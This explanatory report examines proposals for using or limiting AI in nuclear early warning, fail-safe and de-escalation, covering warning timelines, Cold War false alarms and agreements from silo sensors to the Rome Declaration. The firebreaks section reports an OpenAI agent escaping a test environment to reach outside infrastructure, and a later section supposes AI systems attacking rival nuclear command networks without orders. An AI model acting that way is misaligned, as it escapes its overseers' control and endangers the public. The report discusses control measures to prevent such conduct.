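# Could a treaty put AI into nuclear early warning for monitoring, fail-safe and de-escalation?

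## What nuclear early warning does and what a treaty could change

A nuclear early warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and staff that a state uses to detect a missile attack and report it to its leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War, and China is building one now. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions, and send orders to nuclear forces. American staff received false alarms of missile attack several times during the Cold War.

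Some proposals would have rival nuclear states agree to use AI in early warning systems to monitor launches, block mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, or help calm a crisis. Others would have them agree to limit AI in these systems or keep it out. Either kind of agreement has to fit the path a warning takes from a sensor to a head of government, and the few minutes that path allows.

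### From a rocket plume to a decision

Public records describe the American system in more detail than any other. The system first detects a missile with infrared sensors in orbit, which pick out the heat of its burning plume against the background of the Earth, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The established warning satellites orbit about 22,000 miles up, where each stays over the same region. The first generation, the Defense Support Program, began in 1970, and the Space Force retired the program's last two satellites in September 2026, according to Albon's *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). The Pentagon is now adding at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, partly because the older designs struggle to track hypersonic missiles.

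*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline of what would follow the launch of a Russian intercontinental missile. A satellite detects the plume after about one minute and sends the data to several command centres at once. These include NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. By minute four, the warning teams at these two commands must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens the continent. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference between minutes four and nine. The head of STRATCOM then briefs the president on the threat and the response options. Ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen. The president has until about minute 17 to choose, the launch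 order goes out by minute 20, and US land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate investigation (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three conferences of rising seriousness. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts evaluate what the sensors have detected. If the NORAD commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders take first steps to protect their forces. The president joins only at the third level, the missile attack conference. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. There were four threat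 assessment conferences across 1979 and 1980, and nobody had by then ever convened a missile attack conference.

One of those four followed a real launch in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in training. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the president's national security adviser that he had joined the call within a minute and that it had ended after five minutes, once staff had located the impacts in Kamchatka.

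A missile from a submarine close to the coast leaves much less time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives around 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for a sea-based one. On Blair's timetable, the president would still be deliberating when the submarine's missile landed, so every step would have to be shorter. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, US radars in the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of submarine launches off North America. The designers of the later system allowed for such short warnings. Hart and Goldwater found that the satellites and coastal radars sent their data straight to all four main command posts, while data from the other radars went to NORAD first.

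### Why launch on warning makes the minutes matter

Launch on warning is a posture that allows a state to launch nuclear forces after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, uses the official American term, launch under attack, for the option to fire US land-based missiles in that interval. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. In 1959, the presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that early detection would let the United States fire its missiles before it lost them, according to records at the National Security Archive. Planners wrote such options into the US nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

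Estimates of the president's share of the half hour vary. The Congressional Research Service reports less than ten minutes, Blair's timetable leaves about seven, and Lewis allows two or three at best, after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. The estimates probably differ partly because they count from different moments. On any of them, the president has little time to decide whether to launch missiles that nobody can recall.

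Critics of prompt launch, as the Congressional Research Service summarises them, say that a president who had launched nuclear weapons within half an hour in response to one of the Cold War false alarms would have started a nuclear war. They argue that a president without the option of prompt launch would have to wait, and would get better information by waiting. Defenders reply that a president can already choose to wait, and that advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. That reply is convincing when tensions are low, but weaker in a crisis, when an attack seems plausible and a false alarm could do the most harm.

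China appears to be moving towards the same posture. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably made progress in 2024 on an "early warning counterstrike" capability. Its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert. These are American judgements about a secret programme, and the department hedges most of them.

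How much an agreement on AI could achieve depends on a state's launch posture. Better warning data helps a leader who may fire within minutes far more than one who intends to wait until warheads have exploded. States could therefore reduce the danger of false alarms without AI by giving up prompt launch.

### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

Infrared satellites can report a missile launch when there is none. Hart and Goldwater noted that phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off signatures similar to a missile's, and that operators cannot simply make the system less sensitive, because it might then miss a real launch. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examined a declassified instruction from 2011, which STRATCOM may since have replaced. Its drafters wrote that operators can adjust the rate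 of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero. They also set different standards for different users of the same satellites. Commanders in a regional war accept more false reports in return for speed, but warning of an attack on the United States has to be unambiguous.

The United States guards against false alarms with "dual phenomenology", which requires two sensors that rely on different physics to both detect an attack. Satellites detect heat from a burning motor, while radar detects an object in flight. Sunlight on clouds may look like a missile plume in satellite data, but it gives radar nothing to track.

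The benefit depends on the two sensors failing separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each wrongly indicates an attack in one hour out of a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in one hour out of a million. If a shared fault also misleads both in one hour out of ten thousand, joint false alarms become about a hundred times as frequent, and almost all of them come from that fault. Engineers call this a common-cause error, and it can also arise outside the sensors. In June 1980, a faulty chip in a NORAD communications device put imaginary missiles on screens at other command posts, although the sensors had detected none.

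AI could introduce a shared fault of this kind. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, reviewed Chinese technical papers on "fusion", in which software merges readings from many sensors into one verdict. Fusion can cut noise and keep working when a sensor fails. But it can also make the verdict hard to trace back to either kind of sensor, and officers with minutes to spare may trust one confident answer over two separate ones. Richter and Tom infer that China probably lacks a firm two-sensor rule. They admit the evidence is thin, since research papers do not describe operating procedures, and say that finding software that assesses each type of sensor separately would count against their inference. A system built that way could use AI and still keep the cross-check.

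In Blair's timetable, the conference with the president begins on satellite evidence, before radar can confirm it. Faster software cannot shorten the wait for radar, because the missiles must first climb into the radars' view. The new low-orbit satellites do not supply a second kind of evidence, because they too carry infrared sensors.

### What machines do already and what AI could add

Automation in early warning is decades old. At the American radar sites, computers sort objects by type and calculate where they came from and where they will land. The U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* fact sheet describes the operation as "semi-automatic", with trained staff making the final check on whether a warning is valid. According to GAO, processors aboard the new low-orbit satellites will detect possible missiles and work out their tracks before any data reaches the ground. People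 still decide which reports leave the warning centre. Under the 2011 instruction, operators in the regional warning network had to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, though a site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists tasks that AI could take over or improve. AI could classify a signal, for example by comparing a suspected plume with the signatures of known missiles. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. AI could also spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor, and combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single account for officers and leaders.

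The Pentagon is seeking the last of these. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to industry for software that would combine video, radar, satellite imagery and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores. The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably two. The request covers space and missile defence and does not single out nuclear warning. It allows alerts to feed "automated workflows" as well as human analysts, so the software could either increase or reduce the share of judgement left to people.

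Some of these tasks are easier to train a machine for than others. A model can learn to recognise plumes from plenty of examples, because launches are common. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the main US satellite warning base, and hundreds in a day during some recent wars. But there are no examples to teach a model to judge whether a launch begins a nuclear attack, and Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, expects systems trained on other crises to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Agahi adds that the judgement depends on political and military context that the software may lack. Messmer still thinks AI in early warning could help, if it gives leaders more time. Writing a summary for a president falls between the two tasks, because the summary is based on sensor data but someone or something has to choose which doubts to include.

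### Monitoring, fail-safe and de-escalation

Monitoring means detecting and identifying launches. It takes up the first ten or fifteen minutes of the sequence, and it can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real attack.

A fail-safe is a device, rule or procedure that prevents an error or loss of control from causing a launch. Fail-safes apply to weapons and launch orders as much as to warning systems. Blair recalls an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Better satellites would not have caught this error. But a fail-safe that blocks mistaken launches may also stop an order that a president meant to give, which military planners also fear.

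De-escalation means helping governments step back from a confrontation. AI might draft messages, translate, or lay out what an adversary's move could mean. Most of this would have to happen before anyone fires, because the half hour after a launch leaves little time for diplomacy. Success depends on how people respond to the AI's advice, which sensor tests cannot measure.

### How much states could do together, and in what legal form

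At a minimum, states could agree to parallel national measures, with each improving its own safeguards and showing the others little or nothing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the American non-profit that published Lewis's timeline, has worked with three partner organisations since 2020 to promote "fail-safe reviews", in which a nuclear-armed state examines its safeguards against mistaken, accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons.

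Exchanging information requires more of states. China and Russia notify each other of some missile tests and space launches, according to the Department of Defense. Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures, since they currently lack even a common vocabulary for discussing them. A further step is to share what their sensors detect. The United States does this for Canada and Britain, and in 2000 it agreed with Russia to open a shared warning centre, which never opened. The furthest step is to run a warning system jointly, as the United States and Canada do through NORAD, where Americans and Canadians work in the same chain of command.

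NORAD is only a partly encouraging example, because its members expect any attack to come from somebody else. Rivals who shared warning data would be telling each other about their own launches. Each would have to consider whether the other might falsify the data when it mattered most, and whether sharing would expose gaps in its own coverage. Monitoring could in principle work at any of these levels. Fail-safe measures look likely to remain national, since no government will want a rival's software near its launch controls.

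The legal form of an agreement is a separate choice. A binding treaty creates duties under international law, so breaking it is a legal wrong as well as a political one. A political declaration records what governments say they will do but has no legal force. A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that makes rivals' actions easier to interpret without limiting their weapons. The term describes the step's purpose, so the step may be based on a treaty, a declaration or neither. For example, China notified the United States and four other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but it has shown no interest in the regular notification arrangement that the United States wants.

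No treaty on AI in nuclear systems existed when Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) surveyed the field in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. They found a working paper, a political declaration and a non-binding blueprint, and most discussion went no further than keeping a human in the loop. Messmer would start with human control, by extending the US-Chinese understanding on it to all nuclear-armed states, or by accepting unilateral statements if a joint one proves too hard.

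## What has been proposed

Most published proposals would give AI no role in nuclear early warning. The older ones rely on radars, silo sensors and radio signals, while the newer ones would mainly restrict AI or limit the effects of its mistakes. A few accept that AI will help detect attacks but would leave each state to run its own system. Almost all come from outside government, and none is binding on any state.

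### Sensors at a rival's missile silos

A false alarm in one state's warning system could start a war that neither it nor its rival wants, so each has a selfish reason to help the other avoid false alarms. As the American Academy of Arts and Sciences argues in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, the United States and Russia each have to trust the other not to mistake something harmless for an attack.

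In 2003 Russia needed help with early warning. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003) reports that the only satellite Russia had assigned to North America could see the US missile fields a quarter of the time. It summarizes a seminar on a study of the same name, which David Mosher and three colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. According to the Initiative's *Nunn and Turner Urge Presidents Bush and Putin to Address Nuclear Dangers*, Mosher and his colleagues attributed the risk of a mistaken launch to three conditions: each country could hit the other within minutes, Russia had poor warning and few forces that would survive a strike, and US forces could exploit those weaknesses.

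The RAND team examined ten remedies. Mosher told the seminar that he found one particularly compelling, in which each country would place sensors around its missile silos and send the readings to a monitoring centre in the other country. *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Mosher, 2004) lists possible devices, including seismic, temperature and infrared sensors, smoke detectors, cameras, loops of optical fibre, and switches on the silo doors. A module at the silo would collect the readings and transmit them by landline, radio and satellite. A real launch would set off several kinds of sensor at once, so a fault in one device would stand out.

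Silo sensors would fill a gap in the warning sequence. In Blair's timetable, a satellite reports a launch after about a minute, but radar cannot confirm it for another ten or so. Sensors on the ground would detect a silo door opening, and sunlight on clouds could not trigger them. If Russian satellites wrongly showed missiles rising from Montana, officers in Moscow could check the sensors and see that the silo doors there were closed, without waiting for radar. None of this requires AI, because the sensors only need to detect whether a door is open or closed.

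But the protection would be partial, because sensors showing no launch from the silos would not rule out an attack from the sea. Mosher himself warned that American submarines close to Russia could strike within about ten minutes. The sensors could also produce false alarms, and Mosher told the seminar that both sides must be confident that they would not. A failed link could be just as dangerous, because officers in a crisis might take it for the start of an attack.

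Mosher thought it might take many years before the United States and Russia trusted each other enough to invite inspectors into their silos. Yet his timetable had the United States unilaterally putting sensors on silos within two to three years. The two estimates are consistent if the United States began by reporting on its own silos and asked for nothing in return. It would still benefit, because Russia would be less likely to launch by mistake.

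### A radar that both sides would run

Other proposals go further and would have rivals operate a sensor together. Wilkening's *Cooperating With Russia on Missile Defense* suggested a joint NATO-Russian early-warning radar in central Russia. Joint committees examined the idea in a report published by the US National Academies, and saw value in a radar that would track missiles from Iran. It would add to other radars' data by viewing the same missiles from a different angle. It also would not improve Russia's or the United States' defence against a retaliatory strike by the other.

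Sharing early-warning data is much easier when the partners watch a third country, since neither has to report on its own forces. But it is also much less useful, because a radar facing Iran would do little to show Russia that the United States had not fired.

At the RAND seminar, the arms control specialist Rose Gottemoeller described a possible exchange of expertise. She had heard Russian experts argue that Russia, which had better ground-based warning of regional launches, could help the United States develop similar systems. In return, the United States could share what it knew about satellite monitoring.

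### Rules for AI in national warning systems

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) contains the fullest set of safeguards for warning systems that use AI. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The framework followed three years of talks among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These countries are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, known as the P5, and the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

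The two organisations would allow AI to support decisions but not to replace human judgement. Where a state uses "probabilistic" AI to detect threats, they want another source of input for comparison. They would also "air-gap" the launch command from early warning and decision support, leaving no electronic connection between them. They recommend research into redundant algorithms, which would be trained on different data to do the same task.

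These measures would protect against different failures. An air gap would stop faulty warning software from sending a launch order, but the software's output could still convince a president, who is the link between the two systems, that an attack was under way. A second source of input would help with that if it was independent of the first. Two algorithms with different training could both go wrong if they analysed the same misleading satellite image, a common-cause error that radar would guard against better than more software would.

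The Future of Life Institute and its partner are also cautious about the hope that AI will give leaders more time. If software finishes an analysis faster than a human analyst could, the person assessing the result has longer to think. But if both sides use AI to act faster, neither gains an advantage, and both may leave more decisions to machines. The benefit therefore depends on how a state uses the time it saves, and the framework has no rule reserving that time for deliberation.

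Nikita Gryazin argues in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that decision-makers must at least know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The first condition is easy to meet, since it needs only a label. The last is the hardest, because a submarine-launched missile may leave almost no time.

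### National fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe reviews have broad support among groups that work on nuclear risk, partly because they require so little of rivals. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* calls on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use, and presents such reviews as one way to do so. The group stresses that states could act without negotiation, a treaty or verification. It also wanted the P5 to jointly endorse fail-safe measures in connection with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in April 2026.

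The United States conducted a review in 2022, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They want future reviews to consider technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. Gryazin says reviewers could ask whether someone could corrupt an AI tool's input data or output, whether it is still clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt or override an automated process. He wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes, which makes sense for software that developers update often.

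A government that reviews its own nuclear forces may judge them too leniently, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. Its rivals would also learn little, because the most important findings would describe weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that states could share some of their conclusions. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states that already cooperate could develop a common method for assessing AI risks.

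The secrecy matters less here than it would for a limit on weapons, because a state that repairs a faulty safeguard is less likely to launch by mistake even if no other state knows about it. But a review cannot reassure a rival that has no evidence of the results.

### Firebreaks

A firebreak here is a barrier that stops an AI tool from starting or spreading a nuclear crisis. Two versions appeared in the summer of 2026. In one, Gryazin calls for layers of firebreaks that keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. He was responding to an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. He concedes that the incident did not show that a language model could break into nuclear command systems, but thinks it showed that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough.

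Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls for technical talks among the major nuclear powers on automated firebreaks in their command systems. The firebreaks would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Kimball does not provide a design for them.

Gryazin's version would be easier to build, because engineers can specify which files and controls a program may reach. Kimball's requires someone to decide in advance which actions are escalatory, and that often depends on context. For example, sending submarines to sea might protect them from a surprise attack or look like preparation for one. A cautious barrier could block a defensive step that commanders need, a fear military planners also have about other fail-safes.

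Su and colleagues raise a related option, a shutdown mechanism. Major AI companies committed in 2024 to something similar for models whose risks prove intolerable, and a nuclear version could switch off a system before it caused an unintended escalation. However, officers who had come to rely on AI to interpret sensor data might then lack a usable picture of the situation just when they needed one. A shutdown would be safe only if staff could still interpret the data without AI, which they would have to practise.

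### Destroying a missile after a mistaken launch

All these safeguards work before a launch. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, asked what a state could do after one. Safety officers can destroy a test missile that flies off course, but Frankel, a physicist, pointed out that armed missiles had no device for doing this. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort, after such an accident, to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". He found no sign that the US government had officially studied how to do it.

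His system would work in five steps:

1. Radar, silo sensors or early-warning satellites detect the state's own launch.
2. The information goes to a control centre.
3. People with the authority to order a launch decide whether this one was unauthorised.
4. The centre sends a secret code to the missile through a satellite.
5. The state tells the target country where to look, so that it can confirm the destruction.

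Frankel calculated that a satellite in high orbit would need a transmitter of only about 12 watts to reach a warhead anywhere over the half of the Earth below it. The code would be a random 32-bit number matching one stored in the missile. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible codes, so an enemy who tried 100 of them would have roughly a one in 43 million chance of finding the right one.

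Convincing the target country that no attack is coming is harder. Disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but the target would still see an object on its radar and might retaliate. A conventional explosion would be visible, but a state could fake one and leave the warhead intact. Frankel therefore considered setting off the nuclear warhead itself at very low yield, far above the Earth, so that satellites could detect the X-rays.

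The military's main objection has been that the codes could be stolen. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that the US Strategic Air Command refused to fit such devices to operational missiles because it feared the Soviet Union might find a way to blow them all up in flight. Frankel proposes dividing the codes among separate centres and changing them regularly. He would also add a "disable code", which commanders could send after a deliberate launch to switch off the receiver permanently.

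That last precaution would not protect missiles fired on warning. Frankel would not use the disable code for them, so that they could still be destroyed if the warning proved false. Their receivers would stay active for the rest of the flight, so an enemy with stolen codes could also destroy them. This case would worry a military planner most, since an enemy might steal the codes to protect a first strike.

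A device that makes launches reversible might make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel acknowledged that a president might "play chicken" with missiles in flight, but thought nuclear history made this unlikely. But that history comes from a period when no president could recall a missile. He also argued that about 20 extra minutes for assessment would make launch on warning a more credible threat. A threat is more credible when leaders are more likely to carry it out, so this supposed advantage strengthens the objection. The target country would also see the missiles coming and might fire back before anyone destroyed them.

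Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the added complexity and feared it would make weapons less reliable. Even so, the RAND team included the idea among its ten options, and under Mosher's timetable the United States would deploy it within five to seven years. Frankel thought rivals could share the cost of the satellites and keep each side's secret circuits in a separate package.

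### CATALINK

Proposals for de-escalation mostly concern the means by which leaders talk to each other. CATALINK is a design for a hotline that would connect all the nuclear-armed states, where existing hotlines connect two. The idea came out of meetings in California in 2019, and the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes an early version. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) sets out three parts:

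- The Puck is a simple, robust device on which a leader writes and reads text messages.
- The Broker chooses a route for each message.
- The ROCCS is a permanent network that uses several radio frequencies and other channels, so that messages can get through when some links fail.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* proposes a messaging system that would supplement existing hotlines and remain separate from the systems that control nuclear weapons. Each state would build its own devices from public designs, using suppliers it trusts, so rivals would not have to trust each other's equipment. Representatives would exchange encryption keys in person, and only the chosen recipients could read a message. The states would jointly own the fallback network and maintain it by agreement.

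This design does not use AI. The institute lists AI-generated audio and video among the technologies that could disrupt communication between leaders, and a text message with a pre-arranged key is harder to fake than a voice. Its engineers also want users to know what every line of code does, and they plan to prove mathematically that the system works as intended. An AI translator or adviser inside the device would be difficult to reconcile with that aim. Governments could still use AI on their own side to draft or translate messages.

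CATALINK's limits are mainly political. The European Leadership Network and the Institute for Security and Technology say the project is past the concept stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. According to the institute, Switzerland and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons of their own, have agreed to support it through 2027. But the system can reach its goal only if most nuclear-armed states join, and the institute admits that distrust has reduced their interest in hotlines. It believes members would gain something even if only a few states joined.

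A hotline also cannot make anyone answer it or believe the reply. The Puck would deliver messages "in minutes", but a US president facing an intercontinental attack may have seven minutes or less to decide. The Puck would therefore be most useful before any launch, or during a pause after a limited nuclear exchange, when other links might no longer work.

### Accidents that AI might cause between the United States and China

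In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for a newer kind of crisis, in which an AI system interferes with a rival's nuclear command network, or launches a cyberattack, without an order from its government. The rival might have minutes to work out whether the attack was deliberate, according to *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

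Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, both countries could sign the same text and allow very different degrees of autonomy.

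Jiang would add a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country took the response for an attack, the first government could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. But a government that had ordered the attack would have every reason to send the same message. The explanation would be more believable if it came with facts the other side could check, such as which networks the software had entered, or if the sender shut the software down at once.

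The Future of Life Institute wants a channel for the P5 to report malfunctions of AI in nuclear systems. Su and colleagues think hotlines for AI-related operations could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, has proposed a US-Chinese "AI red phone", although it would cover urgent safety concerns about advanced AI in general.

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue since 2019, and participants in it wrote the September proposals. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the dialogue has continued because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust. That may favour modest measures such as a hotline, which two governments can use without much trust in each other.

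### From voluntary steps to a treaty

The proposals differ on how formal an agreement should be. The Future of Life Institute would start with a joint political declaration by the P5 that humans will remain responsible for nuclear decisions. The P5 would also promise not to use AI to attack another party's nuclear command systems or poison its data. The UN Security Council could endorse the declaration, and in its summary of the framework, the institute looks ahead to an eventual global agreement.

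Su and colleagues consider a dedicated forum on AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic, given the poor relations among nuclear-armed states and the wide differences in their technology. They would instead use existing forums to pursue narrow goals that states could reach soon. One is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as a nuclear-armed drone that operates without human control. They say no such system is thought to be in operation, so states would have little to give up. The ban would not affect AI in early warning, but it might have to cover every platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear arms, because a state could otherwise relabel a weapon to escape it.

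They also suggest regulating behaviour instead of technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea and their 1989 agreement on avoiding dangerous military activities. Gryazin's model is the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and announce major exercises. An AI version could begin with voluntary statements on human control and advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

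The most ambitious request came from a three-day conference at the Vatican in July 2026, which ended with participants adopting the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people attended, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear specialists and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The participants called for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that humans keep meaningful control. They also wanted fail-safe reviews, better crisis communications, longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning.

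A smaller gathering in Chicago had laid the groundwork a year earlier. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), with about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts, asked nuclear-armed states for stronger human control over nuclear command, more time to judge whether information is reliable, and more secure lines between governments. Because humans make mistakes too, it also asked for a rule that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its declaration did not call for a treaty on AI.

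The Rome Declaration does not define "reckless", but the word implies that some integration is acceptable. A government could read the wording as a ban only on AI that can launch weapons, and continue to use AI to detect attacks. A stricter government could argue that any AI that shapes a president's view of an attack weakens human control. The vagueness makes the appeal easier to support, but leaves unclear whether the treaty would apply to early warning.

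Kimball also prefers a binding agreement, although he would accept coordinated commitments to human control. Gryazin thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time. He thinks voluntary measures could meanwhile build the habits it would depend on.

### An AI system that rivals run together

None of these proposals would have rival states jointly run an AI system for early warning, fail-safe or de-escalation. The Future of Life Institute and its partner come closest by proposing an intergovernmental agency for AI in nuclear command systems. The agency would recommend standards, suggest common tests, train staff and organise summits. If governments objected, it could begin with training alone. It would not operate any software or receive warning data.

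Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states work together to use AI to reduce nuclear risk, but their examples are national or commercial: American work on the safety of the nuclear stockpile, inspection robots at a Chinese power station, and a tool that Anthropic built with a US agency to detect harmful conversations about nuclear technology. They also suggest training diplomats and officers to recognise AI-generated material, which rivals could plausibly do together.

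The Future of Life Institute itself describes transparency about algorithms among the P5 as perhaps utopian, because states treat these tools as secrets. This may help explain the gap. A shared AI would require rivals to agree on the algorithm as well as the data. Silo sensors and a joint radar require less agreement, since each side can interpret the readings with its own staff and software.

### The proposals compared

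| Proposal | Function | Jointness | Legal form | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo sensors (Mosher) | Monitoring | Live data go to the rival | Unilateral at first | None |
| Joint radar (Wilkening) | Monitoring | Joint construction and operation | Would need an agreement between governments | None |
| P5 framework (Future of Life Institute) | All three | National systems, common standards, possible agency | Political declaration, later a global agreement | Supports warning and decisions, with no link to launch |
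| Fail-safe reviews (Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group) | Fail-safe | National, with some findings possibly shared | Voluntary | A risk for reviewers to examine |
| Firebreaks (European Leadership Network, Arms Control Association) | Fail-safe | National, possibly after joint technical talks | Open | Restricted by barriers |
| Post-launch destruction (Frankel) | Fail-safe | National codes, possibly shared satellites | Parallel national studies and arms control talks | None |
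| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons (Su and colleagues) | Fail-safe | International | Ban, exact form open | Prohibited from controlling nuclear-armed platforms |
| CATALINK (Institute for Security and Technology) | De-escalation | National devices, shared network | Voluntary adoption | None |
| US-China red lines and AI hotline (The Jerusalem Post) | Fail-safe and de-escalation | Bilateral | Open | Barred from nuclear decisions and autonomous attacks on nuclear command |
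| Chicago declaration (Nobel Laureate Assembly) | Fail-safe and de-escalation | National steps, more links between states | Appeal for political action | Under human control |
| Rome Declaration (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly) | Fail-safe and de-escalation | Multilateral | Binding treaty on AI, other steps open | "Reckless" uses prohibited |

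## False alarms on record and what AI could do about them

Four false alarms come up repeatedly in debates about nuclear early warning: two in the United States, in 1979 and 1980, one in the Soviet Union in 1983, and one in Russia in 1995. In both American cases the satellites and radars worked properly, and the error arose in the computers behind them. In 1983 and 1995 the sensors detected something real, and the system misidentified it as missiles. Better software for interpreting sensor data could have helped in those two cases, but it would have had little to correct in the American ones.

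The American alarms are much better documented than the Soviet ones. American officials wrote detailed memos within weeks, and the government has since declassified many of them. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) is based on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because Podvig found almost no documents. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

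### What the American counts include

Hart and Goldwater found that American officers held missile display conferences much more often in the first half of 1980 than in 1979. The officers held 2,159 routine conferences in those six months, or about 12 a day, up from four a day the year before. They also held 69 conferences about possible threats, or one every two or three days instead of every five.

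These figures count meetings, very few of which concerned anything like an attack. Officers held a routine conference when a sensor picked up a harmless physical event, or when staff had moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. The routine count leaves out false messages that computers and communications equipment generated by themselves. NORAD kept no record of those before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought they occurred two or three times a year.

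Computer errors caused two of the four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months, in November 1979 and June 1980, and the Soviet training launch caused a third. The other, in October 1979, began when a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch. This was a plain classification error, which software better at recognising debris might have prevented. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980, which Hart and Goldwater do not count.

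### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

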